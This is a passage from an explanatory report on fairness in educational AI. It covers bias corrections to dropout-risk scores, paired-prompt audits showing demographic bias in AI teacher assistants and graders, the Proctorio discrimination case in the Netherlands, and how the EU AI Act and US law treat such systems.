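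The original method might well have made no changes for these students. Lohia and colleagues tuned it to keep the ratio of the groups' favorable prediction rates between 0.8 and 1.25. For domestic and international students, the correction lowered that ratio from 0.83, which was within the range, to 0.79, just below it.

### Fairness theatre

The researchers define fairness theatre as corrections that make the measures on a college's dashboard look fair while the errors that affect students and advisers stay the same or get worse. It doesn't require intent to deceive. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes the deliberate version, in which someone hides unfairness by choosing a convenient measure. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* uses the theatre metaphor for audits that fail to prevent harm.

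The bias-score correction for gender fits the definition well. The 706 changes for residency don't fit, because they widened the gap in flag rates from 16 points to 20, which a dashboard would have shown. A correction that changes almost nothing, like the decoupled classifiers, doesn't fit either, because the dashboard looks as bad as before.

*Fairness Theatre* blames vendor contracts, arguing that they confine a college to adjusting outputs and hide the decisions that create the disparities. The study has no comparison in which the college could retrain the model, so it can't establish that the contracts are to blame. The researchers built the replica themselves and could have tried retraining it. Evidence also suggests that retraining wouldn't have helped much with the trade-off they measured. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) compared more than 11,000 models and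 found that correcting the most accurate model's output could match the best available combinations of accuracy and equal error rates.

A contract that keeps the model sealed can still do harm in other ways, because correcting the output can't show a college why a student got a particular score or stop the model from treating a transfer as a failure. The researchers want contracts to require regular audits and give colleges a right to have the model retrained. But the worst results in their study came from an automatic rule about group size and from the fairness targets the researchers had set, not from the sealed model.

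### Would better-chosen corrections work?

To test whether poor choices had caused the failures, the researchers reran two corrections for residency with a different definition of disadvantage. The software now selected the group with the lowest rate of predicted success, which was domestic students, instead of the smallest group.

The reject-option correction resets predictions for students whose chance of success is between 40% and 60%. It predicts success for those in the disadvantaged group and flags the rest.

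| | No correction | Reject option, smallest group | Reject option, lowest predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic students flagged | 24% | 29% | 21% |
| International students flagged | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Domestic students wrongly flagged | 7.9% | 11.7% | 5.2% |
| International students wrongly flagged | 1.9% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| Domestic students missed | 44% | 38% | 50% |
| International students missed | 56% | 58% | 46% |

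The new definition reduced the gap in missed students from 12 points to 4, with the remaining gap in favor of international students. It also reduced the gap in wrongly flagged students from 6 points to 1 and shortened the list by about 4%. *Fairness Theatre* emphasizes the harm to domestic students, whose rate of missed students rose by 6 points, and says less about international students, whose rate fell by 10. The correction missed about 230 more of the roughly 11,100 students who didn't finish. That is a real drawback, but this is still the study's best result for residency.

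The bias-mitigation correction made no changes under the new definition. The researchers also warn that a low rate of predicted success doesn't prove that a group is disadvantaged, and that students and staff might choose differently. Still, a college could have caught the original mistake by comparing the groups' results before and after the correction, using only the scores and its own records.

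A more direct approach is to fix the length of the list and divide the places between the groups so that the list includes the same share of each group's students in need. Giving a group more places always includes more of its students in need, so for any total number of places, essentially one division makes the shares equal. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tried this on four problems, including school dropout in El Salvador, where the education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students at highest risk in the state of San Salvador. The uncorrected models there showed a large disparity between students who were old for their grade and the rest. Dividing the places by group substantially reduced such disparities in all four problems. The share of selected people who were correctly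 chosen changed by no more than 1 percentage point, although the school results covered few years and were uncertain.

*An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2021) then compared this approach with several others on the same four problems. Only the methods that used separate thresholds for each group consistently removed the disparities. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), separate thresholds are also, in theory, the best possible correction for several common fairness tests, including statistical parity and either version of equal opportunity.

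The Ontario figures suggest that it would work there too. By a rough calculation, if about 560 places on the list moved from domestic to international students, the list would include about 53% of those who won't finish in each group. In total, it would include only about 50 fewer students who won't finish, out of 5,900. The loss is small because the students who swap places are all close to the threshold. A domestic student who drops off the list has a slightly higher than even chance of not finishing, and the chance for the international student who takes the place is slightly lower than that.

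A college would still have to defend treating two students with the same score differently, and the division works only for groups large enough to measure. In *Predicting Early Dropout*, for example, Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021) corrected dropout scores at a European university and brought one error rate close to equal across most groups while keeping the scores calibrated. But they tested the correction on only 258 students, and women made up 9% of the students in the study.

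All these studies tested lists against past records, so none shows whether the extra students on a corrected list would benefit. International students may need different help from domestic ones, such as language support or visa advice, and an adviser who sees only a color won't know which help a student needs. The rebalanced Ontario list would still miss 47% of the students in each group who don't finish. Catching more of them would take a more accurate model or enough advisers to handle a longer list.

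## Generative AI assistants for teachers

Generative AI assistants give teachers paragraphs of text, such as comments on an essay or a plan for handling a student's behavior, whereas an adviser at the Ontario college saw only a color for each student. These products run on a large language model, often one that another company built. The vendor adds its own instructions and templates for common tasks, and sometimes connects the model to the school's records. The teacher can use the text, edit it or ignore it.

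The error rates used for risk scores are hard to apply to a generative AI assistant because it has no threshold and flags no students. Auditors usually check whether its text changes when only the student's identity changes.

Fairness test results can differ between a model and a product built on it. Carnegie Learning, which makes the adaptive tutor MATHia, also makes a chat tutor called LiveHint AI. In Digital Promise's *How We Respond to the Unique Challenges of AI in EdTech Development* (2025), the company's director of AI engineering describes how it and university researchers tried different models in the chat tutor. Simulated students stated an identity, changed dialect or made typing errors. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the tutor was more likely to switch languages when a student mentioned being Spanish, and to use simpler language when the student made typing errors. This is a vendor's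 account of its own product, but it shows why a school would want the tutor tested in the form students use.

### Plans for Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that studies young people's use of technology, published an assessment of four assistants: Gemini in Google Classroom, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and MagicSchool. It tested Gemini and MagicSchool on behavior plans.

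According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), the testers wrote a prompt describing a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran it 50 times with names associated with white students and 50 times with names associated with Black students, half of them male and half female. Chalkbeat does not report how many different names they used.

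Gemini's plan for Annie focused on calm responses and "consistent positive reinforcement". The plan for Lakeesha included "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for desired behavior. The plan for Kareem included clear expectations and teaching replacement behaviors, but had no reinforcement and no guidance on responding to aggression.

Chalkbeat describes the plans for Black-coded names as more punitive overall. The quoted examples only weakly support that, since an immediate response isn't necessarily a punishment and Kareem's plan is more thin than harsh. Common Sense Media's online assessment, *AI Teacher Assistants*, gives no figures for the name test, so readers can't tell how often the plans differed or by how much.

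After Chalkbeat asked about the findings, Google turned off the Google Classroom shortcut for generating behavior strategies while it did more testing. Google and MagicSchool said they could not replicate the results. MagicSchool added that it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter students' names, which would prevent this problem if teachers complied. Robbie Torney, who directs AI programs at Common Sense Media, said companies should consider removing such tools until they improve them.

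### Why one plan looks fine

The behavior-plan test is a paired-prompt audit. The auditor writes one request, changes only the detail that signals identity, and sends each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. The auditor then scores every answer on some feature and compares the scores across groups.

Suppose a tool recommends positive reinforcement in 80% of plans for white-coded names and 60% of plans for Black-coded names. A teacher whose plan for Lakeesha lacks it has no reason to be suspicious, since a fifth of the plans for white-coded names lack it too. Prothero (2025) reports in *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?* that Torney thought the real plans for Black-coded names looked "pretty good" until he compared the two whole samples.

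With 50 plans in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this 20-point gap would run from about 2 to 38 points. A company repeating the test at this size would find a statistically significant difference only about 60% of the time, even though the bias is real. A failure to replicate is therefore weak evidence against bias unless the company reports how many plans it generated, and neither company's published statement gives that number. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap, between 80% and 70%, would take about 290 plans per group.

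The number of names matters separately from the number of plans. If results vary between names with variance *v*, and between runs of the same name with variance *r*, then for *k* names with *n* runs each, the variance of a group's average is

*v* / *k* + *r* / (*kn*)

Extra runs reduce only the second term. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit, used two names per group. If Greg Baker had been the only white man's name, the model gemma3 would have seemed to rate every minority patient's pain higher than a white man's. His average rating was 7.67, compared with 7.73 to 7.83 for the other names, including the second white man's. If Common Sense Media used only a few names, some of the differences it found could have a similar cause.

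In an example from *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), ChatGPT gave a third-grader's work 1 point out of 2 when the prompt described the student as white and 0 when it described the student as Black. Hardy also shows that adding a space or two to a prompt can produce a very different document, so a single pair of answers like this can't separate the effect of race from ordinary sensitivity to small changes in the prompt.

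### Different comments on the same essay

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) reports a much larger test of writing feedback. The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama) to comment on each of 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They then repeated the request with one sentence added about the writer, such as a statement that the student was Black or was learning English.

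For each description, the researchers listed the 20 words that most distinguished the resulting feedback from feedback on the same essays with a contrasting description or no description. They then measured the share of the feedback's words that came from that list, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic.

| Description added | Share of listed words without it | Increase with it |
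|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.0% | 1.9 points |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Asian | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| Female | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| English learner | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 4.3 |

Feedback for "Black" students used words like "powerful" and "perspective" more often and "evidence" and "unclear" less often. Feedback for "Hispanic" students focused more on formal English and family. In a comment with 200 counted words, listed words would increase from about two to six for "Black" students, a difference that a teacher reading one essay would hardly notice.

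The table somewhat overstates the effect, because Tan and colleagues chose each word list from the same feedback in which they then counted the words. For race and gender, only 24% to 38% of the top words were the same in both writing assignments, although many of the others were near-synonyms. The test is still good evidence that these models respond to a stated identity. When the researchers gave only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the effects were smaller, less consistent and often noisy. This is a reason for caution about the behavior-plan test, which relied on names.

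It is hard to say which group gets better feedback. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that small word changes, such as "he" to "she", had small to medium effects on essay feedback. Feedback was often more directive on essays with female cues and offered more choice on essays with male cues. Tan and colleagues found almost the reverse, with "consider" and "may" more common in feedback for girls and "try" more common in feedback for boys. Different advice can also be appropriate. An English learner may want help with grammar, but it becomes a problem if comments on grammar replace comments on the argument.

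Sparks (2026), in *AI Changes Its Feedback on Students’ Writing When It Knows Their Race*, notes that products such as MagicSchool and SchoolAI commonly use the models Tan and colleagues tested, but that the study didn't include the newest models. Tan and colleagues also sent their requests directly to the models, without the instructions a product would add. Few teachers would type in a student's race, but The Hechinger Report points out that an assistant connected to school databases may receive it anyway. A Texas teacher told Sparks that, instead of giving a student's race, she describes the skill she wants to develop, such as moving from three sentences to five.

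### Different marks for the same work

Some models marked identical work differently even in mathematics, which leaves less room for opinion. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a conference paper, had eight models mark two versions of the same student's work 30 times each. One version mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Both had four of six answers right and should have scored 67%.

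Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the poorer-sounding student 10 points lower, and GPT-4 Turbo 2 points lower. GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. The other five models wrongly gave both versions full marks.

The effect size reported for Gemini, 3.45 standard deviations, is very large, but it is measured against the variation between repeated markings of the same work, which is usually much smaller than the variation between students' marks. The 10-point gap is easier to interpret, but it comes from only one pair of work samples.

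Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, in *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, found no effect of dialect. They took 394 real student answers, each with a feature of African American English such as "they is", and made a copy of each with only that feature changed to standard English. GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4. The originals averaged 0.02 points lower, with a confidence interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher, so a large penalty for a single feature is unlikely. But most copies still contained other nonstandard grammar or errors, so a student who writes entirely in dialect could face a larger penalty.

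Changing the instructions had a much bigger effect. When the prompt told the model not to penalize dialect, scores rose by 0.34 points for the originals and 0.26 for the copies. Siedahmed and colleagues suggest this could reduce bias. However, the new prompt also no longer required a complete explanation for full marks, which could have raised scores for everyone. Either way, a vendor's instructions can affect marks more than the dialect feature did, so testing GPT-4o alone can't show how a product built on it will mark.

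Removing names from essays may not hide the writers' backgrounds. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found no significant overall effect of gender on essay scoring, but scoring errors for non-native English speakers increased when the model correctly identified them as non-native. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested a model on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. At every proficiency level, the model scored writers with European first languages higher than writers with East Asian ones. Both studies compare different people's essays, so real differences in the writing may explain part of the gaps.

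### Explanations, advice and tutoring

Income often affects models' explanations to students more than race or gender does. *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2025) tested nine models on more than 17,000 explanations and found the least bias by sex and race and, on average, the most by income. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) tested four models with Indian and American student profiles. Race, caste and gender made no significant difference in most conditions, but all four models gave more complex explanations to students described as high-income. In one comparison, GPT-4o mini's explanations for richer Indian students were 0.43 grade levels harder.

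*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) examined 756 combinations of task, student group and amount of information about the student, using six models. Only 111 combinations (15%) showed a significant effect. But in graduation planning, when the models had little other information about a student, they rated low-income students 0.59 points lower on a four-point scale than students without that label, and affluent students 0.39 points higher.

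*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whole tutoring conversations. Five models tutored the same simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and only the description of the student that the tutor received changed. Another model judged each of the tutor's turns, for example on whether it offered a usable next step or gave away the answer. The effect size, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither group tends to get better tutoring. Zhao and colleagues treat anything beyond 0.10 in either direction as meaningful.

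The largest effects were in physics, where changing the student's first language gave an average absolute *r* of 0.28 for a DeepSeek model and 0.21 for GPT-5 mini. Gender and income had smaller effects. These averages ignore the sign of *r*, so they don't show which group got better tutoring. GPT-5 mini answered 150 physics questions. With that many pairs and no ties, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.075 even if the tutor treated both groups identically, and ties would raise it. Results just above 0.10 are therefore weak evidence of unequal treatment, though 0.28 is harder to attribute to chance.

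Zhao and colleagues also compared a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a version trained further for tutoring. In physics, the extra training reduced the effect on the tone of corrections from 0.29 to 0.16. In mathematics, it raised the average effect of first language from 0.07 to 0.14. A vendor that tested only the original model would have missed both changes.

A tutor may also give wrong answers more often to students who write in dialect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rephrased questions that models had answered correctly in standard English into other varieties of English. On one broad knowledge test, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points for African American and Singaporean English. Part of that drop was inevitable, because some of the original correct answers were lucky and accuracy that starts at 100 percent cannot rise. Accuracy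 still fell, but by less, when the comparison included all the questions.

### What the teacher does with the draft

A paired-prompt audit examines only the text the model produces, so it can't show which plans teachers used, how they changed them or what happened to the students. It also doesn't test how teachers word their requests. Common Sense Media described every student's behavior in the same words, but teachers may not. Chalkbeat notes that Black students are more likely to receive harsh discipline for subjective reasons such as "disruptive behavior". If teachers describe the same conduct more severely when the student is Black, an assistant that ignores names will still produce unequal plans.

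Teachers often send AI-generated feedback without editing it. Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback*, examined 1,349 drafts of feedback on short answers, mostly in chemistry and computer science. The 117 teachers sent 78% of the drafts unchanged, and about half never edited one. When they did edit, they usually shortened the text.

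If teachers edited a random 22% of the behavior plans in the earlier example, and every edit removed the difference between groups, the 20-point gap would shrink to about 16 points. Teachers may well read a behavior plan more carefully than a 43-word comment on a chemistry answer. Their edits could also widen the gap. Borchers and colleagues did not compare edits by student group.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a randomized trial in a large undergraduate course, recorded the AI's suggestions, what teaching assistants did with them, and how well students then revised their essays. Teaching assistants adopted 3,141 of the AI's comments, which made up about half of all the feedback they gave. They also reversed nearly three of the AI's judgments per essay. Students who received feedback written with the tool made better revisions. Splitting these records by student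 group would show whether all groups benefited equally, and whether the teaching assistants narrowed or widened any gap in the AI's suggestions.

No published study appears to have done the same for behavior plans. Common Sense Media advises teachers to avoid using AI for them, and to apply extra scrutiny if they do. Scrutiny can catch a bad plan, but a teacher with only one aggressive student has no other plan to compare it with. A district could compare plans if it kept each request, draft and final plan, along with a record of the student's later suspensions. It would need hundreds of plans and would have to compare students whose behavior was similar, which is difficult if the only record of that behavior is the teacher's description.

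## Whether the law tests the model or the service

A school district could compare hundreds of AI-written behavior plans, but a student who suspects unequal treatment usually has only her own experience as evidence. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took her exams at home in 2020–21 because of the pandemic. VU used Proctorio, a program that checks for the student's face through the webcam before showing the exam questions, then monitors the student's movements. According to her complaint, she regularly got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", had to log in again during exams, and worked with a lamp shining in her face so the software would detect her.

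VU denied that Pocornie's skin color had anything to do with it. The vendor had told the university that an outside investigation found nothing wrong. Pocornie then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which judges complaints under Dutch equal treatment law. Its rulings aren't binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022).

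### Who has to prove what

A webcam check that every student must pass looks neutral, so the complaint was about indirect discrimination. In such cases the claimant presents facts that make discrimination plausible. The other side must then show that it did not discriminate or that the practice was justified. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) adds that a lack of transparency can be a reason to shift the burden of proof, since a claimant can't produce evidence that only the other side holds.

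The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights shifted the burden of proof in an interim ruling in December 2022. Its press release, *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), gives two reasons. Both sides agreed that the software had caused Pocornie trouble on several occasions, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. The Institute accepted this research, although it was not about Proctorio, because Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, and the EU's Court of Justice allows claimants in that position to rely on more general data.

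VU's evidence was insufficient for both the model and the service. The vendor's study of the model was not public, so nobody could check it. The university's login records concerned the service but did not provide a sufficient comparison between Pocornie and other students. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to produce better evidence.

In October 2023 the Institute ruled that VU had not discriminated against her by using the software. The university had shown that she had no more problems in her exams than other students did. The ruling, quoted in Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), attributed one slow login and one restart to other causes, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses". The Institute added that Proctorio or similar software could still discriminate in other situations.

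General research on a type of model was therefore enough to raise the suspicion, which was then rebutted with records of one student's sessions. Neither the research nor the records showed how well Proctorio detected darker-skinned students at VU.

### Why one student's records can't settle it

Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) criticizes the Institute for judging Pocornie's case in isolation. The digital rights group also says it analyzed the statistical report that a VU professor wrote for the university, and disputes that the report proved the software was fair. The first criticism correctly identifies a limit on what the ruling can show, although the Institute did have to decide whether VU had discriminated against this student.

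Suppose the software fails to find a face in 2% of exams taken by light-skinned students and 6% of those taken by dark-skinned students. If the failures are independent and everyone takes five exams, 73% of the dark-skinned students will have no failures, and 10% of the light-skinned students will have at least one. A dark-skinned student could easily have no more trouble than her classmates even though her group's failure rate is three times as high. When she does have a failure, there is a one in three chance that it would have happened at the lower rate too, so a university can often find another explanation.

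By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting that gap would take about 370 exams in each group. A large university could collect that many in a single exam period, but it would also have to know which students have darker skin.

Login records can also miss the disadvantage. If a student switches on a lamp and the software then finds her face, the records show a successful check but not that she took the exam with a light in her eyes. VU's explanation also raises a different fairness problem. Students with less money are more likely to have a poor connection, but Giannopoulou, Ducato and colleagues point out in *From data subjects to data suspects* that discrimination law does not directly protect people with limited internet access.

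Outsiders can sometimes test the model themselves. *Watching the watchers* (2022) examined Examplify, another exam program, which used a publicly available face recognition model to confirm each student's identity. In datasets chosen to resemble exam conditions, the model failed to match an average of 11.47% of pairs of photos of the same person, and in some datasets the results varied considerably by race. Matching a face to a photo is harder than finding a face, so the figure can't be applied to Proctorio. The study also describes how the service could respond to a failed match by sending the exam to a human reviewer, who might start out assuming that the student had cheated.

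The Institute did find discrimination in how VU handled Pocornie's complaint. The university took seven months to deal with it, and Erasmus Magazine reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. In *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), VU apologizes for making her feel unheard and promises to review the complaints procedure. No test of a face detector would have revealed the delay, though a better detector might have prevented the complaint.

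### What a fairness measure can contribute in court

The Institute later commissioned a study of how far statistical fairness tests match the legal test for discrimination. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, concludes that the two partly overlap but that statistical tests can never replace a court's judgment. A court can accept unequal results if the practice has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for achieving it, and causes harm that is reasonably proportionate to the benefit. The risk of discrimination also depends on features of the service: what happens to the people selected, whether a person reviews the decision, and whether an accessible complaints process corrects mistakes in time.

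Weerts gives the example of a recruiter whose algorithm selects 60% of men and 33% of women. It selects 40% of men and 30% of women with little work experience, and 80% of both men and women with a lot. Experience therefore explains most of the gap. But the legal question is whether the job requires that experience, and we can't tell from these figures. At DUO, comparing students within each type of education would have made the gap in risk scores look smaller, but the government later accepted that education type was not a justified criterion.

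The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026) says that no general threshold marks the point at which a difference becomes discrimination, and that Dutch courts have no uniform way to measure such a difference. The guidance advises organizations to leave out a variable if the statistics don't make its effect clear. If an algorithm selects a protected group too often without justification and nobody can fix the problem, the organization may not use the algorithm.

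That advice is stricter than the ruling on VU. It also suits a risk score better than a face detector, which has no single variable that a university could remove.

Equality law can apply to any stage of a service. A Dutch court, for example, threw out evidence from a home visit because of how DUO had selected the student. But the law is usually enforced only after someone complains, and a student who was never flagged for help may not know there is anything to complain about.

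### Which educational uses the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires checks before anyone complains. It places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, and its list of these includes four educational uses:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning students to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the result steers what a student learns next
- assessing what level of education a student should receive or can access
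- monitoring students for forbidden behavior during tests

Not every AI system in a school is on the list, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. A listed system can be exempt if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers students' emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

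The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The table applies these definitions to services like those described earlier, as if all of them operated in the EU. The classifications are interpretations of the Act, and no court has ruled on them.

| Service | Likely position under the Act |
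|---|---|
| Tutor that decides when a student has mastered a skill | High-risk |
| AI that marks essays towards a grade | High-risk |
| Exam monitoring such as Proctorio | High-risk |
| Course placement by a fitted formula | On the list, if so simple a formula counts as AI |
| Exam grades calculated from a school's past results | On the list, with the same doubt |
| Dropout score that tells a counselor whom to see first | Unclear, because the list doesn't name dropout prediction |
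| AI-written behavior plans | Probably not on the list |
| DUO's fixed scoring rules | Probably not AI |

DUO's checks are the case here in which discrimination is best documented, yet the Act might not have applied to them at all.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in late July 2026, delayed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for educational and other listed uses as December 2, 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that this date covers education. AI built into products already covered by EU product safety law has until August 2, 2028.

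### What the vendor must do and what the school must do

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. At VU, Proctorio's maker would be the provider and the university would be the deployer. A college that builds its own early-warning model, as Centennial did on a commercial platform, would generally be both.

The Act requires providers to examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps to prevent them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people and the setting the system is meant for. Providers must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The Act does not name a fairness measure, so a provider can choose equalized odds, statistical parity or something else, as long as it suits the system's purpose. The instructions for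 use must give the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. After the sale, the provider must keep collecting data on how the system performs.

Under these rules, VU should have received more than an assurance that an outside study had found no problem. It would still not be entitled to the study itself, although regulators can demand the vendor's technical documentation.

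A deployer's duties are lighter:

- It must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.
- It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.
- It must monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the automatic logs for at least six months.
- It must tell students when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

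A public school or college, or a private one that provides a public service, must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before first using it. It has to identify the groups likely to be affected, the harms they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and how the school will handle complaints. Students can ask the school to explain the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

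The duty to do an impact assessment comes closest to covering the whole service. If VU had done one, it would have had to consider what would happen to students whose faces the software could not find, and who would answer them. But the assessment is a forecast. The school must update it if the facts change, though it doesn't have to compare it with what later happened to each group.

Much of the evidence for compliance will be documents, which can improve without any change to the product. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems for Education*, Hillman, Barud and colleagues had an AI tool read the public documentation of Thrively, a platform that assesses students and recommends careers, and answer ten questions about fairness. The tool found nothing on any of them. The researchers then added their own fairness section to the documents, and the tool reported that Thrively mentioned a fairness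 measure. They meant this to show that their tool works, and it does show that the tool can detect missing text, but it also shows that a school could get a better report on the same software.

### When the vendor's word is enough

The Institute did not fault VU for failing to test Proctorio beforehand, because it accepted that the university had relied on the vendor's information while under pressure from the pandemic. Before the ruling, Giannopoulou and colleagues had argued that universities must make sure a practice doesn't unduly disadvantage any students before they introduce it, and choose a vendor accordingly. A university that bought the same software today, without the emergency, would have a much weaker excuse.

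Data protection law already puts the main responsibility on the institution. Giannopoulou and colleagues reviewed eight European decisions on exam monitoring and found that all of them treated the school or university as the party that decides how and why student data are used. The Portuguese authority added that a vendor is also responsible when it uses the data for its own purposes, such as improving its product. These decisions hardly dealt with discrimination. In a case brought by a student council in Amsterdam, the court expected the students to explain what alternatives to exam monitoring existed, whereas the Institute had required VU to provide evidence about its software.

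The Institute said in 2024 that schools "must make demands of software suppliers" on equal treatment, privacy and transparency (DutchNews.nl, 2024). A single school has little power to insist on this, but the AI Act strengthens its position by requiring suppliers to provide some of the information. The text of the Act requires the provider to design the system to meet the accuracy requirement, although Hillman and colleagues read that requirement as binding schools as well.

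Responsibility is least clear when unfairness depends on both a vendor's model and a college's use of it. A vendor's dropout score may be accurate for every group, but the college may set a threshold that misses more at-risk students in one group than in others. The vendor can then show that it tested its product, and the college can show that it followed the instructions.

### Unequal effects in American law

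In the United States, the main federal law on race in education is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers any school or college that takes federal money. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court decided that individuals can sue under it only over intentional discrimination. The decision left federal agencies to act against neutral rules with unequal effects, which their regulations prohibited.

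The federal government has since withdrawn from much of that work. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to make enforcing rules on unequal effects a low priority, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed those rules from its Title VI regulations. An American student in Pocornie's position who sued under Title VI would have to show that the college meant to discriminate. Research on face detection would not come close to proving that, nor would a large gap in failure rates alone.

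Some states go further. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local government bodies from using criteria or methods of administration that have the effect of discriminating by race, color, national origin or gender, and it lets individuals sue. "Methods of administration" is broad enough to cover both the score and how staff act on it. California's privacy regulations give people the right to notice and information, and in some cases the right to opt out, when a business uses automated technology for significant decisions, including educational ones. These duties begin in January 2027 but don't cover public schools, because they apply to businesses.

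Colorado's AI law of 2024 came closest to requiring a recurring check on the deployed system. As passed, it covered decisions about educational enrolment and opportunities, defined discrimination to include unlawful unequal effects, and required deployers to review each high-risk system for discrimination at least once a year. Legislators then postponed its start to June 2026 to give themselves time to rework it. In December 2025 another executive order criticized the law by name and directed a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

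### Results that nobody has to count

The invented college could meet all the main duties in the EU AI Act even though its advisers reached fewer flagged students in one group than in the other. The vendor's model passes its tests in both groups, the college's input data are sound, trained staff oversee the scores, and the logs show what the system produced. But the Act requires logs of events in the AI system, and an adviser's phone calls happen outside that system. The college would have no record of how unequally it helped the two groups unless it chose to keep one.

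The provider's monitoring after the sale doesn't cover the advisers' work either. It concerns how the AI system performs, and the provider would see the advisers' results only if the college collected them and passed them on. If the college did discover a gap between groups in those results, equality law might require it to act, provided the groups differ in a protected characteristic such as race. The law would often not apply if they differ only in income.

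Measuring the gap also requires data on group membership, which European schools often don't have. The Digital Omnibus extended the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick. The Institute's guidance suggests having the national statistics office calculate the group figures, as it did for DUO's students. These measures make it easier for a school to measure its results but don't require it to do so.

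The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights is one of the bodies responsible for fundamental rights under the AI Act. Its adviser Tim Peute says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that a regulator should look at the broader context as well as bias in the data. Until a regulator does this, a school that wants to know whether its service helps every group equally has to count the results itself or require the vendor to do so in their contract.

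## Fairness as a service-level indicator

Companies that run large websites measure their performance continuously, because a page that worked at launch can fail a week later. Google calls this practice site reliability engineering, and its engineers have written handbooks on what to measure and how to respond when a number gets worse. Fenu and colleagues report a similar idea from one participant in the 2022 survey of people who build educational AI, who compared fairness guarantees to the contracts of cloud-computing companies, which may have to pay a penalty if they break a promise. They also suggest treating fairness as "a key indicator for the service", but they don't say what a college would measure or who would pay the penalty.

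### Indicators, objectives and agreements

Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes a service-level indicator as a carefully defined measure of how well a service works for its users, such as the share of requests that end in an error. A service-level objective is a target for an indicator, such as an average search time under 100 milliseconds. A service-level agreement is a contract that attaches consequences to meeting or missing the objective. People often say "agreement" when they mean "objective", so Google suggests asking what happens if the service misses its target. If there is no explicit consequence, it's an objective. These definitions come from the original edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which the company has since completely rewritten.

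Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends writing an indicator as the number of good events divided by the total number of events. The difference between the target and 100% is the error budget, which is how much the service can fail and still meet its target. With a target of 99.9% and 3 million requests in four weeks, the budget is 3,000 failures. Someone with the authority to make trade-offs owns the target, and a written policy states who will do what when the budget runs out.

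Google also warns that measuring response time at the server can miss delays caused by faulty code on the page, so a measurement in the user's browser is closer to what the user experiences. Testing a dropout model is like measuring at the server, because it leaves out everything that happens between the model's score and its effect on the student.

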